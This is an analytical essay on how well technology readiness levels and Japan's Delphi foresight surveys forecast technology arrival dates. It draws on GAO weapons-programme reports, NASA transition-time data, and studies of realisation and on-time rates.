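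None of these studies had two teams rate the same technologies separately and report how often they agreed, so the size of the disagreement is unknown. Ratings that fall over time give a rough idea of it. McKeon (2012), in *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems*, tabulated how many critical technologies GAO's yearly reports listed as mature in eight programmes. For a family of military radios, the count was 19 out of 20 in 2009, 12 out of 20 in 2010 and 11 out of 19 in 2011. The radios probably did not get worse, so either the 2009 ratings were too high or the requirements had changed. A change in requirements can properly lower a level, because the level applies to a particular use. Metcalf and colleagues also found components whose levels fell because the technology had not worked as expected or because an old part did not meet the new requirements. More often, levels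 were out of order because offices had processed the paperwork on different dates.

A programme can also look mature by leaving a technology off its list of critical technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 11 programmes on a fast-track route had started since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. The Army identified them for one of these programmes, the XM30 combat vehicle, seven years after it joined the route, and then rated several as immature.

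### What happened to programmes that started early

The strongest claim for readiness levels comes from a 1999 GAO study of 23 technologies, four from commercial firms and 19 from five weapon programmes. Auditors asked the managers of each technology what level it had reached when it entered the product's design, and compared the answers, which ranged from 2 to 9, with the product's later cost and schedule. GAO concluded that levels were "reliable indicators" of how the technologies would fare. Programmes whose key technologies started at levels 6 to 8 were meeting their targets, while those that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large cost increases and delays.

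The report gives cost and schedule figures for only four products, which together used 13 of the 23 technologies. These figures were not final because at least one of the products, the Comanche, was still in development.

| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
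| Ford's Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

This is a very small sample. Of the four products, the two with the lowest levels slipped. If levels had nothing to do with slippage, that would happen by chance one time in six.

The selection of cases also makes the pattern look stronger. GAO chose commercial firms known for developing advanced products quickly, and a mix of weapon programmes that had and had not run into problems. The managers rated their technologies after they knew how the programme had gone, and someone whose project was 88% over budget might well remember the technology as less mature than it was. Both failures were Army weapons and both successes were commercial products, so the table cannot separate the effect of maturity from other differences between military and commercial projects. GAO acknowledged that changes in the Comanche's scope, funding and pace had contributed to its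 delays.

The details of the cases are better evidence than the totals. The Comanche's rotor and engine started at level 5 and caused few problems. Its integrated avionics and infrared sensor started at level 3, and neither had passed level 5 about ten years later. These technologies shared a customer and a budget, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between an Army helicopter and a Jaguar, although the ratings are still retrospective.

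### Regressions on later programmes

Later researchers tried to measure the relationship across more programmes, and some reported a very close fit. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reviewed regressions of cost and schedule growth on readiness levels and found published $R^2$ values of around 0.9 or above. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted line accounts for, so 0.9 would make the readiness level an excellent predictor.

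The risk analyst Edmund Conrow redid some of these calculations and got much weaker results. On data from one study of NASA programmes, his regression of schedule change had an $R^2$ of 0.26. He also repeated a 2008 study of spacecraft by Dubos, Saleh and Braun, correcting for the number of terms fitted to a small number of data points, because a curve with several adjustable terms can pass close to a few points even when there is no relationship. The corrected $R^2$ was 0.52 for one regression and 0.02 for another. An $R^2$ of 0.26 would still be useful to someone managing many programmes, but would be little help in predicting the schedule of a single one.

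Katz and colleagues (2015) compared two groups of weapon systems instead of fitting a curve. According to the literature review in *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021), Katz's team found that systems at level 7 or higher when full development began were less likely to fall behind schedule during that phase than systems below level 7. The team found no relationship between readiness level and changes in cost. These results support GAO's claim about time but contradict its claim about money.

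Ritschel and colleagues studied the 43 of 165 Air Force research programmes that had usable records. Programmes with mature technology were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth. In discussing aerospace programmes, they suggest that an office whose technology is progressing may add both money and time to keep it on track. That could explain the higher cost growth, but not why programmes with mature technology ran late less often. Their maturity variables include the last level a programme reported, so their results partly reflect that programmes which went well ended at higher levels, which doesn't help anyone forecasting at the start. They also tested 19 pairs of variables at a time and counted any result with a p-value below 0.1 as a possible finding, a threshold that about two in every 19 would pass by chance alone.

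The largest of these samples is 151 observations of major defence programmes from 2007 to 2017. In *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, Kamp and Malalla found that a one-unit rise in relative schedule change multiplied the odds of a lower readiness level by about nine, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 34. But they estimated the levels themselves from the tests each programme had completed. A late programme has usually completed fewer tests, so some of the connection is built into the data. Their model also predicts readiness from schedule growth, which is useful to an auditor looking at a programme already under way but does not show that an early readiness level forecasts a delay.

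### Mature technology in late programmes

McKeon used GAO's reports to reach the opposite conclusion to GAO. Of the eight weapon programmes he followed from 2003 to 2011, six had all their critical technologies listed as mature at some point, but he writes that significant delays and cost overruns followed. He concluded that readiness levels "are not a good indicator of program performance".

His best example is the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an armoured carrier meant to bring marines ashore at high speed. The reports listed all its critical technologies as mature in 2005, but by 2011 its cost per vehicle had risen by 122%. GAO's 1999 study had presented the vehicle, then called the Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, as an example of good practice, within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates. GAO had rightly warned that the programme was too young to show real consequences.

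McKeon's case has weaknesses too. Two of his six programmes, the Reaper and Global Hawk drones, had almost no increase in unit cost after their technologies matured, though McKeon notes that a larger order helped hold down the Reaper's. He doesn't compare the six with similar programmes that started production with immature technology, so he can't tell whether mature technology helped. His cases do show that mature components are not enough to keep a programme on time. But GAO could still be right that immature technology causes delays, because a programme can also be late for many other reasons.

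The Pentagon created a fast-track route for programmes that could produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. GAO's 2026 assessment found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, meaning level 6 or lower, and some were at level 3 or 4. Seven of the eight programmes that GAO was tracking on the route at the time of the assessment still had immature technologies. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines is now due to provide its first capability 14 years after joining the route. Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, said in comments carried by Army Times that using the route to mature technologies "is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster".

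GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter, which entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has been flying since the 1970s, so it was bound to be easier to develop than a hypersonic missile. High levels and easy projects often go together, and GAO's comparison does not show how much each contributed to the F-15EX's speed. The finding about the 18 programmes is stronger as evidence of how officials use levels, because officials had the ratings, or could have obtained them, and set a five-year limit regardless.

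### How long each step takes

The best public data on the time between levels come from a 1999 study of aeronautical technologies at NASA. El-Khoury and Kenley later reanalysed these data. Interviewers asked NASA staff how many years each of 19 technologies took to move from one level to the next. Twelve had reached level 9, and records for the other seven stopped at level 6.

The data come from staff remembering events from years before, and the interviewers filled in some values that nobody could recall. One technology, a set of graphite-fibre bushings for jet engines, is recorded as spending exactly 1.9 years on each of the eight steps, which looks like a remembered total divided by eight. The study also includes only technologies that reached level 6 or 9, so anyone using its times to estimate how long a technology will take has to estimate the chance of failure separately.

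Most steps were short, but a few were very long. Going from level 5 to level 6 usually took two years or less, but the tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel so that it can take off like a helicopter, took 22 years. Including it raises the mean time for the step from 1.4 years to about 2.5, while the median stays at one year. El-Khoury and Kenley therefore recommend medians for small, lopsided samples like this one.

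El-Khoury and Kenley also compared ways of calculating a confidence interval for the median. The simplest is to rank the 19 values and take the fifth and the fifteenth. By this method, the median time to move from level 5 to level 6 is probably between six months and two years. They got narrower intervals from the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the original data and measures how much the median changes. Both methods estimate only the median, and individual technologies varied far more, taking from five weeks to 22 years for the same step.

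Uncertainty about the time remaining should shrink as a technology moves up the levels, since fewer steps are left. El-Khoury and Kenley measured this uncertainty as the standard deviation of the time left to reach level 9. It was more than ten years up to level 5 and 5.6 years at level 6, and they took the sharp drop as support for GAO's advice to wait for a high level before starting development. But the drop depends almost entirely on one aircraft, the tiltrotor. Without it, the standard deviation in their data is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6. The advice may still be sound, but these figures do not show that the risk falls at level 6.

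El-Khoury and Kenley found that how quickly a technology had advanced predicted its later speed at the early readiness levels, but not at the higher ones. The time taken to move from level 2 to 3 had a correlation of 0.9 with the time from 3 to 4. The time from 4 to 5 had no correlation with the time from 7 to 8, perhaps because after level 6 a laboratory passes the technology to the engineers who build the operational system.

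El-Khoury and Kenley then tested about a dozen forecasting methods by hiding a technology's later steps and predicting them from the earlier ones. The best method had a combined error score of 11.2, 15% lower than the 13.2 they got using the median. Most methods that used a technology's history beat the median only in the early steps, and errors grew for all of them in the last steps, where there were just 11 data points. The researchers warn that the best method might have been lucky with this sample, and suggest using medians until someone has tested it on more data.

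They also had a much larger set of 582 Army technologies, but its dates come from project plans, not from records of what happened. After adding random errors to imitate real delays, they found that the steps take distinguishably different amounts of time. This is good evidence that Army planners allow different times for different steps, but weak evidence of how long the steps actually take. Another study found similar transition times at NASA and in the Department of Energy's nuclear programmes, but it was also small and covered only some of the steps, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

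### From level 4 to level 8

Suppose a technology has just worked in a laboratory, at level 4, and someone wants to know when a finished and tested version will exist, at level 8. The time needed is the sum of four steps:

$$T_{4\to 8} = X_{4\to5} + X_{5\to6} + X_{6\to7} + X_{7\to8}$$

where each $X$ is the number of years that a step takes. The NASA data have all four values for 12 technologies.

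| Technology | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport surface traffic adviser | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Runway grooves | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Flow visualisation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Particle imaging of airflow | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Engine monitoring | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Graphite-fibre bushings | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
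| Wing for light aircraft | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 8.0 |
| Electrical de-icing | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Fly-by-light controls | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Propfan engine | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 12.0 |
| Supercritical wing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 15.0 |
| Tiltrotor | 1 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 31.0 |

The median total time is 7.8 years and the mean is 9.0. The times range from 1.9 to 31 years, and the middle half fall between about 3.5 and 10 years. For an aircraft technology that reached level 4 at the start of 2026, these figures give a median date of late 2033 and a range from late 2027 to 2057. A planner who quoted the median with a margin of two years on either side would have been right for five of the 12 technologies.

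With only 12 cases, the median itself is uncertain. The ranking method uses the third and tenth values as the ends of its range, so the median could be anywhere from 2.5 to 12 years.

The median times for the four steps are 1, 1, 1.25 and 1.35 years. They add up to 4.6 years, much less than 7.8, because the sum describes a technology with no unusually slow step, and most technologies have one. Eight of the 12 spent three years or more on at least one step, but the slow step varied. The supercritical wing, designed to reduce drag near the speed of sound, took 12 years to get from level 7 to level 8, after three quick steps. Project plans that assume a normal time for every stage also leave out the slow step, so most of them are very likely too optimistic.

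### Simulating a whole system

A product usually depends on many technologies and cannot be finished until the slowest is ready. Metcalf and colleagues built their method around this. A typical modernised warhead has 30 to 50 major components, and the agency cannot build the first production unit until every one has reached level 8. They collected about 50,000 records on some 400 components, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the time for each step between levels, and added the steps together to get a distribution for each starting level. They then ran many simulations, drawing a random time for each component and recording when 95% of the components had reached level 8. They assumed that managers would deal with the last few by changing the scope or adding staff.

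If 30 components of a weapon each have an independent 95% chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all of them are ready is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. The weapon would probably be late, even though a planner who looked at each component separately would see no cause for concern.

The method differs from El-Khoury and Kenley's in ways that make its dates too early. It uses means and normal distributions, which are symmetrical, although the NASA times have a long tail on the slow side. It also adds the variances of the steps, which assumes that a component that is slow at one step is no more likely to be slow at the next. Metcalf and colleagues note that their first data came from two programmes near completion and one that was halfway, so the components that had reached levels 7 and 8 were probably the easier ones, and the method would miss "the components that caused the program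 to slip schedule."

Even so, for a new warhead the method gave a longer estimate of the development phase than the official plan did, because the warhead's technologies were less mature than those of earlier warheads at the same point. Nobody can yet say which was closer, because the new warhead was still in development and the published charts use altered data in place of the restricted results. Unlike El-Khoury and Kenley, Metcalf and colleagues did not report testing their method by hiding known outcomes and trying to predict them.

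### What the number leaves out

Readiness levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks technologies without measuring the distance between ranks. El-Khoury and Kenley, following Conrow, note that the letters A to I would do just as well. The four steps from level 4 to level 8 took less than two years for the airport software and 31 years for the tiltrotor. Averaging levels can also mislead. A system with one part at level 9 and another at level 3 averages 6, which sounds acceptable, but it can't work until somebody finishes the second part.

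Conrow tried to measure the distances between readiness levels by asking experts to compare the maturity of each pair of levels. His formula is approximately $0.346 + 0.012 \times \text{TRL}^3$, which puts level 6 only about a third of the way to level 9. This matches engineers' sense that the later steps are larger. But El-Khoury and Kenley object that nobody knows what it means for one technology to be 2.5 times as mature as another, and that a useful calibration would use something measurable, such as the odds of meeting a schedule. The formula also does not convert levels into years.

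A readiness level also describes what a technology has already done, not how hard the remaining work will be. A technology at level 6 can need longer and more expensive development than one at level 2. GAO's guide mentions a supplementary method, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, in which assessors estimate the work, cost and time needed to reach the next level. These estimates are forecasts, and they depend on the assessors' judgement like any other expert forecast.

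Assessors usually rate each technology separately, so the ratings often leave out the work of making components operate together. The contractor for the Comanche's avionics had trouble getting the modules to work at the same time within the size and weight limits. Software is also easy to overlook. McKeon found that GAO's write-ups of a missile-warning satellite programme between 2003 and 2007 had only three sentences about software, while listing all three critical technologies as mature. In 2007 the spacecraft's control software failed in testing. The Pentagon estimated that the redesign would delay the first launch by at least 15 months and cost about $414 million.

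Weak demand can hold a technology back for longer than engineering problems do. Ford's voice controls for cars were at levels 3 to 5 from 1983 and stayed in its research base for ten years. By 1993 processors were fast enough, memory was cheap, and customers wanted more features with fewer distractions. Ford then took two years to reach level 8, and the controls appeared in the 1999 Jaguar. Ford's night vision system also reached level 8, but the Jaguar team turned it down because it cost too much.

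## Did the technologies that expert panels dated arrive on time?

Unlike readiness levels, Delphi surveys ask experts for a date. Japan has run these surveys since 1971, so the early forecasts are old enough to check. The first five surveys covered 4,320 topics and looked about thirty years ahead. Other countries have also held large Delphi surveys, but much of the research on them is about method. For example, *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (2022) assesses how well the organisers ran the surveys, not whether the forecasts came true.

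Official checks of the Japanese record found that about 70% of topics came true, while a 2026 study of the transport topics put their accuracy at 25%. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the checkers counted.

### What the official checks counted

From the fifth survey on, the organisers also graded the topics of a survey from about twenty years earlier each time. In 2009, during the ninth survey, they regraded the topics of all of the first five. Yokoo put the share of topics realised at around 70%, including those realised only in part.

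The 70% mostly measures how well the people who wrote the list chose its topics. It does not measure the accuracy of the dates, which were the respondents' main contribution, because the graders did not compare forecast years with actual ones. The checks also had no comparison group, such as a list of plausible technologies that non-experts wrote, so it is hard to know whether 70% is impressive.

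Most of that 70% is partial realization. The Institute for Future Engineering's 2011 *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the grades each survey received about twenty years after it took place.

| Survey | Topics | Year graded | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
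| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighting each survey by its number of topics, about 18% had fully happened after twenty years, and 71% had happened at least in part.

The fully realised share fell from 28% to 10%, which may mean the experts were getting worse. The institute points to a change in the topics. From the third survey on, more of them were about explaining a phenomenon or about a technology spreading through society, and graders find it hard to say when a technology has finished spreading. But this change was too small to explain the whole fall. Topics about developing a technology went from 37% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. Even if every fully realised topic in the first survey had been about development, that change would only have lowered the rate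 from 28% to about 20%.

The forecast dates probably matter more. Respondents expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to arrive relatively soon, but fewer than 2% in the fifth. Yokoo found that topics with early dates generally had high realisation rates. Many topics in the fifth survey were also not yet due when the panels graded them in 2009, so the 10% is poor evidence of a decline in skill.

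According to Yokoo, the share of topics that are fully realised rises as the years pass, but the share not realised at all does not fall below about 30%. Some of those topics are still too hard to achieve after several decades, and others have become obsolete.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) later checked 1,596 topics from the fifth (1992), sixth (1997) and seventh (2001) surveys. It again reported that about 70% were fully or partly realised. The sample consisted of 1,065 topics from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier graders had marked as unrealised. The rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone could be anywhere from 67% to 77%, depending on how many of those 147 had since been realised. A topic that appeared in both the sixth and seventh surveys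 counted once, in its newer form, which sometimes had a harder target.

### What counts as partly realised

A grade of "partially realized" can mean very little. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, and the panels gave every one of them that grade in 2009.

One of the thirteen, expected in 2016, was that human efforts such as better use of natural energy would help to balance the earth's heat budget. Another, also expected in 2016, was that gene therapy would become practical for many diseases caused by gene defects, but European regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2012. A third was explaining how individuals age and using that knowledge in anti-ageing treatment. A strict grader would have marked all three as unrealised. Space tourism has a better claim to be counted as realised, because by 2009 a few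 people had paid for trips to the International Space Station.

Yokoo treats the early arrivals as a sign that experts had been too cautious about biology and medicine. Respondents dated 46 life science topics, nearly half of those in the field, to after 2010, and the panels graded 29 of them as at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics arrived early. Generous grading may explain some of the difference, since partial progress is easier to see in understanding the brain than in building a power station that does not yet exist. If the difference is real, no single correction would work for every field, because adding five years to each date would improve the energy dates but make the life science dates worse.

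### The 25% for transport

*Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues, 2026) examined 167 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001, ranging from high-speed rail to self-driving cars. The average accuracy over 647 observations was 25%, and accuracy was lowest for aviation and rail. HSE University summarises the results in *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*.

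The figure almost certainly depends on the forecast dates, which makes it closer to an on-time rate than a realisation rate, although the university explains it as meaning that "three out of four forecasts have not been realised". The study scored the two rounds of questioning separately, and the first got 26.4% while the second got 23.4%. If the score were the share of topics that had come true, it would be the same for both rounds unless the researchers had used different topics for each, because asking people again has no effect on whether a technology exists today.

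Much of the difference between 25% and 70% arises because the official graders count a technology that arrives many years early or late as a success, while a checker who looks at dates counts it as a miss.

Transport is also a difficult field, and Yokoo lists it with energy as having a low realisation rate even under the official rules. Tatiana Kulakova, who directs a transport institute at HSE, attributes the difficulty to long-lived infrastructure, slow-moving institutions and environmental constraints. Unlike a new drug, which existing hospitals can use, a new kind of train needs tracks, stations and regulations to change together.

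The transport study and the later official check also differ in what they count. The transport study's 647 observations come to almost four per topic, presumably because topics recur from one survey to the next and each survey had two rounds. A technology that panels kept postponing could therefore count as several failures in that study, whereas it counted once in the official check.

No published figure applies both rules to the same topics, so the gap of 45 percentage points can't be divided among these causes. The 25% is more relevant to a reader who wants to know when something will arrive, but it comes from a single field with a poor record. It is still in line with other date-based scores. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which forecasts for the next ten years were right 38–39% of the time, and those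 for eleven years or more 14% of the time.

The transport researchers found that forecasts were most accurate for technologies in early research and for those already spreading, and least accurate in between, when a technology first enters practical use or is going through its first improvements. They had expected forecasts to improve as a technology came closer to use, and they call this drop in accuracy the "forecastability pit". Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that technologies at this point often fail for economic reasons. Experts may also be unable to tell which of several similar solutions will win, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

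The 167 topics leave few in each stage, and the pattern may not hold in other fields. If it did, that would matter because topics about putting a technology into practical use were the largest group in the 1992 survey, at 40%. The pattern fits the NASA data on readiness levels, where most technologies had one slow step that was not evident from their earlier progress.

### Why topics failed

When the panels marked a topic as unrealised, they also recorded why. Technical difficulty was the most common reason, and its share grew with each survey. Social obstacles and lack of demand were more important in the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had more topics about how people would live.

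The reasons for failure varied by field. In health and medicine, technical problems accounted for more than 75% of the failures. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans, and in some cases the most common one. In computing and electronics, and especially in communications, a rival technology often arrived first. In the fourth and fifth surveys, the panels gave this reason for around 30% of failures.

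A forecast that names the wrong technology may still be right about what people will be able to do. The 1992 panel expected a worldwide network of ISDN, a digital telephone service, by 2004. The panel grading this forecast in 2009 marked it as unrealised because an alternative had appeared, but by then people could exchange data with almost any country over the internet. The 1987 panel expected electronic newspapers delivered by satellite or terrestrial broadcast to arrive in 2001. These failed for lack of demand, but people were reading the news on websites.

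Solar cells show the same problem over a longer period. The 1971 panel expected materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and the graders accepted that as realised. Later panels expected large-area cells above 20% made of amorphous silicon, a cheap material without a regular crystal structure, first by 1998 and then by 2004, but these did not arrive. In the 2009 survey, the organisers stopped naming the material and asked about cheap thin-film cells at 20% or better, which were expected to be developed by 2019 and in general use by 2027. Meanwhile, manufacturers brought ordinary crystalline panels past 20% and greatly cut their price. The amorphous silicon dates were therefore little help in predicting when solar power would become cheap and efficient.

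Some topics failed for reasons other than engineering. The panels blamed social problems for the lack of a working method to dispose of high-level nuclear waste, which the 1992 respondents had expected by 2009, and for the failure of organ transplants to approach European and American levels by 2001. Respondents had usually been less enthusiastic about the topics that failed for lack of demand, so a low importance score gave some warning, but it was a weak guide in general. The institute's importance index averaged 65.5 for fully realised topics, 67.2 for partly realised ones and 61.6 for unrealised ones.

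### Dates that kept moving

When each new survey puts a technology the same number of years away, that is the clearest sign that the panel does not know when it will arrive. Five of the surveys that Yokoo examined included treatments to stop cancer from spreading through the body.

| Survey | Expected year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
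| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general clinical use | 14 and 23 |

Two years appear for three of the surveys because they listed the topic under two fields. The expected wait for the technique hardly changed over 32 years. Yokoo remarks that forecasts in the surveys normally fall 15 to 20 years ahead, so respondents may simply choose that range for something important that they consider possible but can't yet see how to do.

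Readers can check for this pattern before the outcome is known by comparing surveys that cover the same topic. If the predicted date has moved back by about as many years as have passed between surveys, the newest date contains almost no information about timing. If the predicted wait is shrinking, the panel may be seeing real progress.

The test doesn't work as well when the topic changes. The 1971 panel expected a system to control road traffic across big cities by 1983. Later panels gave dates of 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003. By 2005 the topic had become managing demand for road space, and by 2009 the organisers had split it into separate topics, such as coordinating traffic signals with engine controls. The graders accepted the 1982 version, which described a system widely used in medium-sized and large cities, as partly realised. This shows how much an outcome can depend on the wording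 of one version.

### Cloning came 18 years early

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's body cell, was born in July 1996 but not announced until February 1997. The respondents who dated livestock cloning to 2015 did so shortly before the announcement, so they may have been forecasting something that already existed.

Earlier panels had done better. In 1971, respondents expected a technique for producing identical laboratory animals from cultured body cells by 2000. Researchers in Hawaii reported cloned mice in 1998, so the forecast was only about two years too pessimistic. The 1982 panel expected laboratories to be using cloning and similar techniques widely by 1999. Later panels were asked about growing an animal from an embryonic stem cell, and the 1992 panel gave 2011 while the 1997 panel gave 2015. These topics differ in species and starting cell, so the dates are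 not directly comparable, but specialists appear to have become more pessimistic in the last years before the breakthrough.

Another case supports Yokoo's view that the surveys lose the opinions of a far-sighted minority. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) describes a survey conducted a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents suggested in their written answers that these materials, which conduct electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than any known before, might come soon. The published result did not reflect that view.

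These examples do not prove that planners should listen to the minority on a panel. Most surveys probably contain a few people who expect a breakthrough soon, and most of them are probably wrong. People remember only the ones who turned out to be right. To find out whether outlying answers are worth following, someone would have to score all of them, including the optimistic forecasts for cancer drugs and room-temperature superconductors.

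### Software without errors did not come

In 1992, respondents expected that advances in verification (checking that software does what it is supposed to do) would make it possible to develop large programmes quickly and without errors. They expected this to happen in 2009 and ranked it among the 100 most important topics in the survey. In 2009, the graders marked it as unrealised and attributed this to technical difficulty.

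That grade was clearly right for large software, but verification had made progress. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaved as its specification required. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the work took many person-years. NISTEP now counts a technology as technically realised once it has clear prospects in a laboratory, and by that definition the forecast arguably came close. It did not come close for a company that wants to build a banking system or an aircraft's controls and be sure that the software contains no errors.

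The topic also combined two developments, speed and freedom from error. The later official check allows a partial grade when some of the items in a topic have happened, so a grader could award one once programmers were producing large software quickly, even if it was still full of bugs. That grade would overlook freedom from error, which people most need before they rely on the software. The Institute for Future Engineering uses this topic as its example when explaining the grades.

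Both this forecast and the one for cloning were for dates about 17 or 18 years ahead. One panel underestimated cloning and the other overestimated this method, plausibly because cloning had to succeed in only one laboratory animal, while the method had to work on every large programme. Two cases can't show that this explanation holds in general.

### Does asking again improve the dates?

Yokoo and Koshiba studied the effect of the second round in the tenth survey, held in 2014. In that survey, 4,309 people answered the first questionnaire, about 932 topics, and 1,933 answered the second.

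Only the dates changed much. The average importance rating moved noticeably for about 2% of topics. The median date for technical realisation moved by more than a year in 28% of them, becoming later in 22% and earlier in 6%. The median date for social realisation became later in 25% and earlier in 6%. Medians that moved usually became later by two or three years.

Respondents left about 85% of their technical dates and 82% of their social ones unchanged. Those who changed an answer usually moved towards the most common one. People who had given early dates, up to 2020, tended to add about two years and sometimes five. About a fifth of those who had chosen a year after 2030 changed their answer, nearly always to one at least five years earlier.

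The most common answers were round numbers. In the first round, the median date for technical realisation was exactly 2020 or 2025 for 607 of 931 topics. It is hard to believe that two-thirds of new technologies would become feasible in one of two years. The second round strengthened the pattern in some respects, since the ranges around the median shrank in 41% of topics for technical realisation and 57% for social realisation, and many settled at about five years. These dates are better read as "in roughly five years" or "in roughly ten" than as specific years.

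It is unclear whether the later dates are more accurate. Yokoo and Koshiba interpret the first-round dates as slightly optimistic, so moving them later could help. But in the transport study, the second round scored three points lower than the first. If the 647 observations divide about equally between the rounds, that is a difference of around ten forecasts, which is too few to settle the matter but does count against the idea that repeating the survey reliably improves accuracy. Olesia Maibakh, who led the study, thinks feedback pressures people to conform and suppresses unusual answers that might have been right. She suggests replacing the second round with meetings where experts discuss why they disagree, though this would bring back the influence of forceful personalities, which the Delphi method was designed to keep out.

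Researchers disagree on whether a second Delphi round brings experts closer together. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, analysed five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia. In most cases, the answers were more spread out in the second round and the importance ratings had shifted systematically. Yokoo and Koshiba found that importance ratings barely changed and that the range of dates clearly narrowed. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Yokoo and Koshiba ignored changes in importance of less than 0.3 on a four-point scale, and measured the spread of dates by the range of the middle half of the answers, which a few extreme answers do not affect. Sokolov and colleagues used variance, which is very sensitive to extreme answers.

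### Who answers

Some experts who answer the first round of a survey don't answer the second. In earlier surveys more than 80% of respondents returned the second questionnaire, but in 2014 only 45% did, and the average number of answers per topic fell from 64 in the first round to 29 in the second. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of people who stayed with those of people who dropped out. Overall, the answers of these two groups differed more than the results of the two rounds did, so some of the apparent change in expert opinion came from a change in who answered. The medians also moved more often for topics with few respondents. Among topics with fewer than ten, between a quarter and a half shifted, depending on the measure.

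Most respondents are not specialists in the topics they date. In the 2014 survey, 10% to 20% rated their expertise on a topic as high, about 30% as medium and about 60% as low. The survey excluded people who said they had no expertise. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, studied the fifth survey, which also mixed specialists with less expert respondents, and concluded that groups of experts alone would give more reliable results.

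This is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that specialists give more accurate dates. Kondo and Hiromatsu published five years after the survey, when very few of its topics had reached their forecast dates, so they could not have compared most of the dates with what happened. Specialists may agree more closely and still be wrong, as the livestock cloning forecast suggests. Using only specialists would also leave few answers. The first round of 2014 averaged 64 respondents per topic, so the highly expert group would have had about six to thirteen people, around the size at which medians became unstable.

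Researchers could use the tenth survey to answer several of these questions. First-round respondents expected 865 of its 931 topics to be technically realised by 2025, so nearly all of those dates have now passed. NISTEP has the answers from both rounds and each respondent's stated expertise. If graders recorded the year each topic was realised, they could calculate on-time rates for each round, and separately for specialists and everyone else. None of the official checks of the earlier surveys did this.

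## Do experts date technologies better than trend lines do?

The main alternative to asking experts is extrapolation. A forecaster fits a curve to past values of a measured quantity, such as the price of a solar panel, and reads off the year when the curve reaches a chosen target. Trend lines have usually been more accurate than experts on timing. But most studies compare expert forecasts of one thing with trend forecasts of another, and many technologies have no trend to extrapolate.

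### Whether and when

For a study commissioned by the Pentagon, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues collected published forecasts and checked them against later events (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013). The team verified 310, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), and recorded nine attributes of each, including its method, horizon and field. A forecast succeeded if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of its horizon, so one made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

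Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. However, expert forecasts had the highest number of events that actually happened. The team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

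A plausible reason is that specialists know which ideas are sound and which laboratories have money, but not which step will be slow. The Japanese surveys also fit this pattern, since about 70% of topics came at least partly true while the date-based score for transport was 25%.

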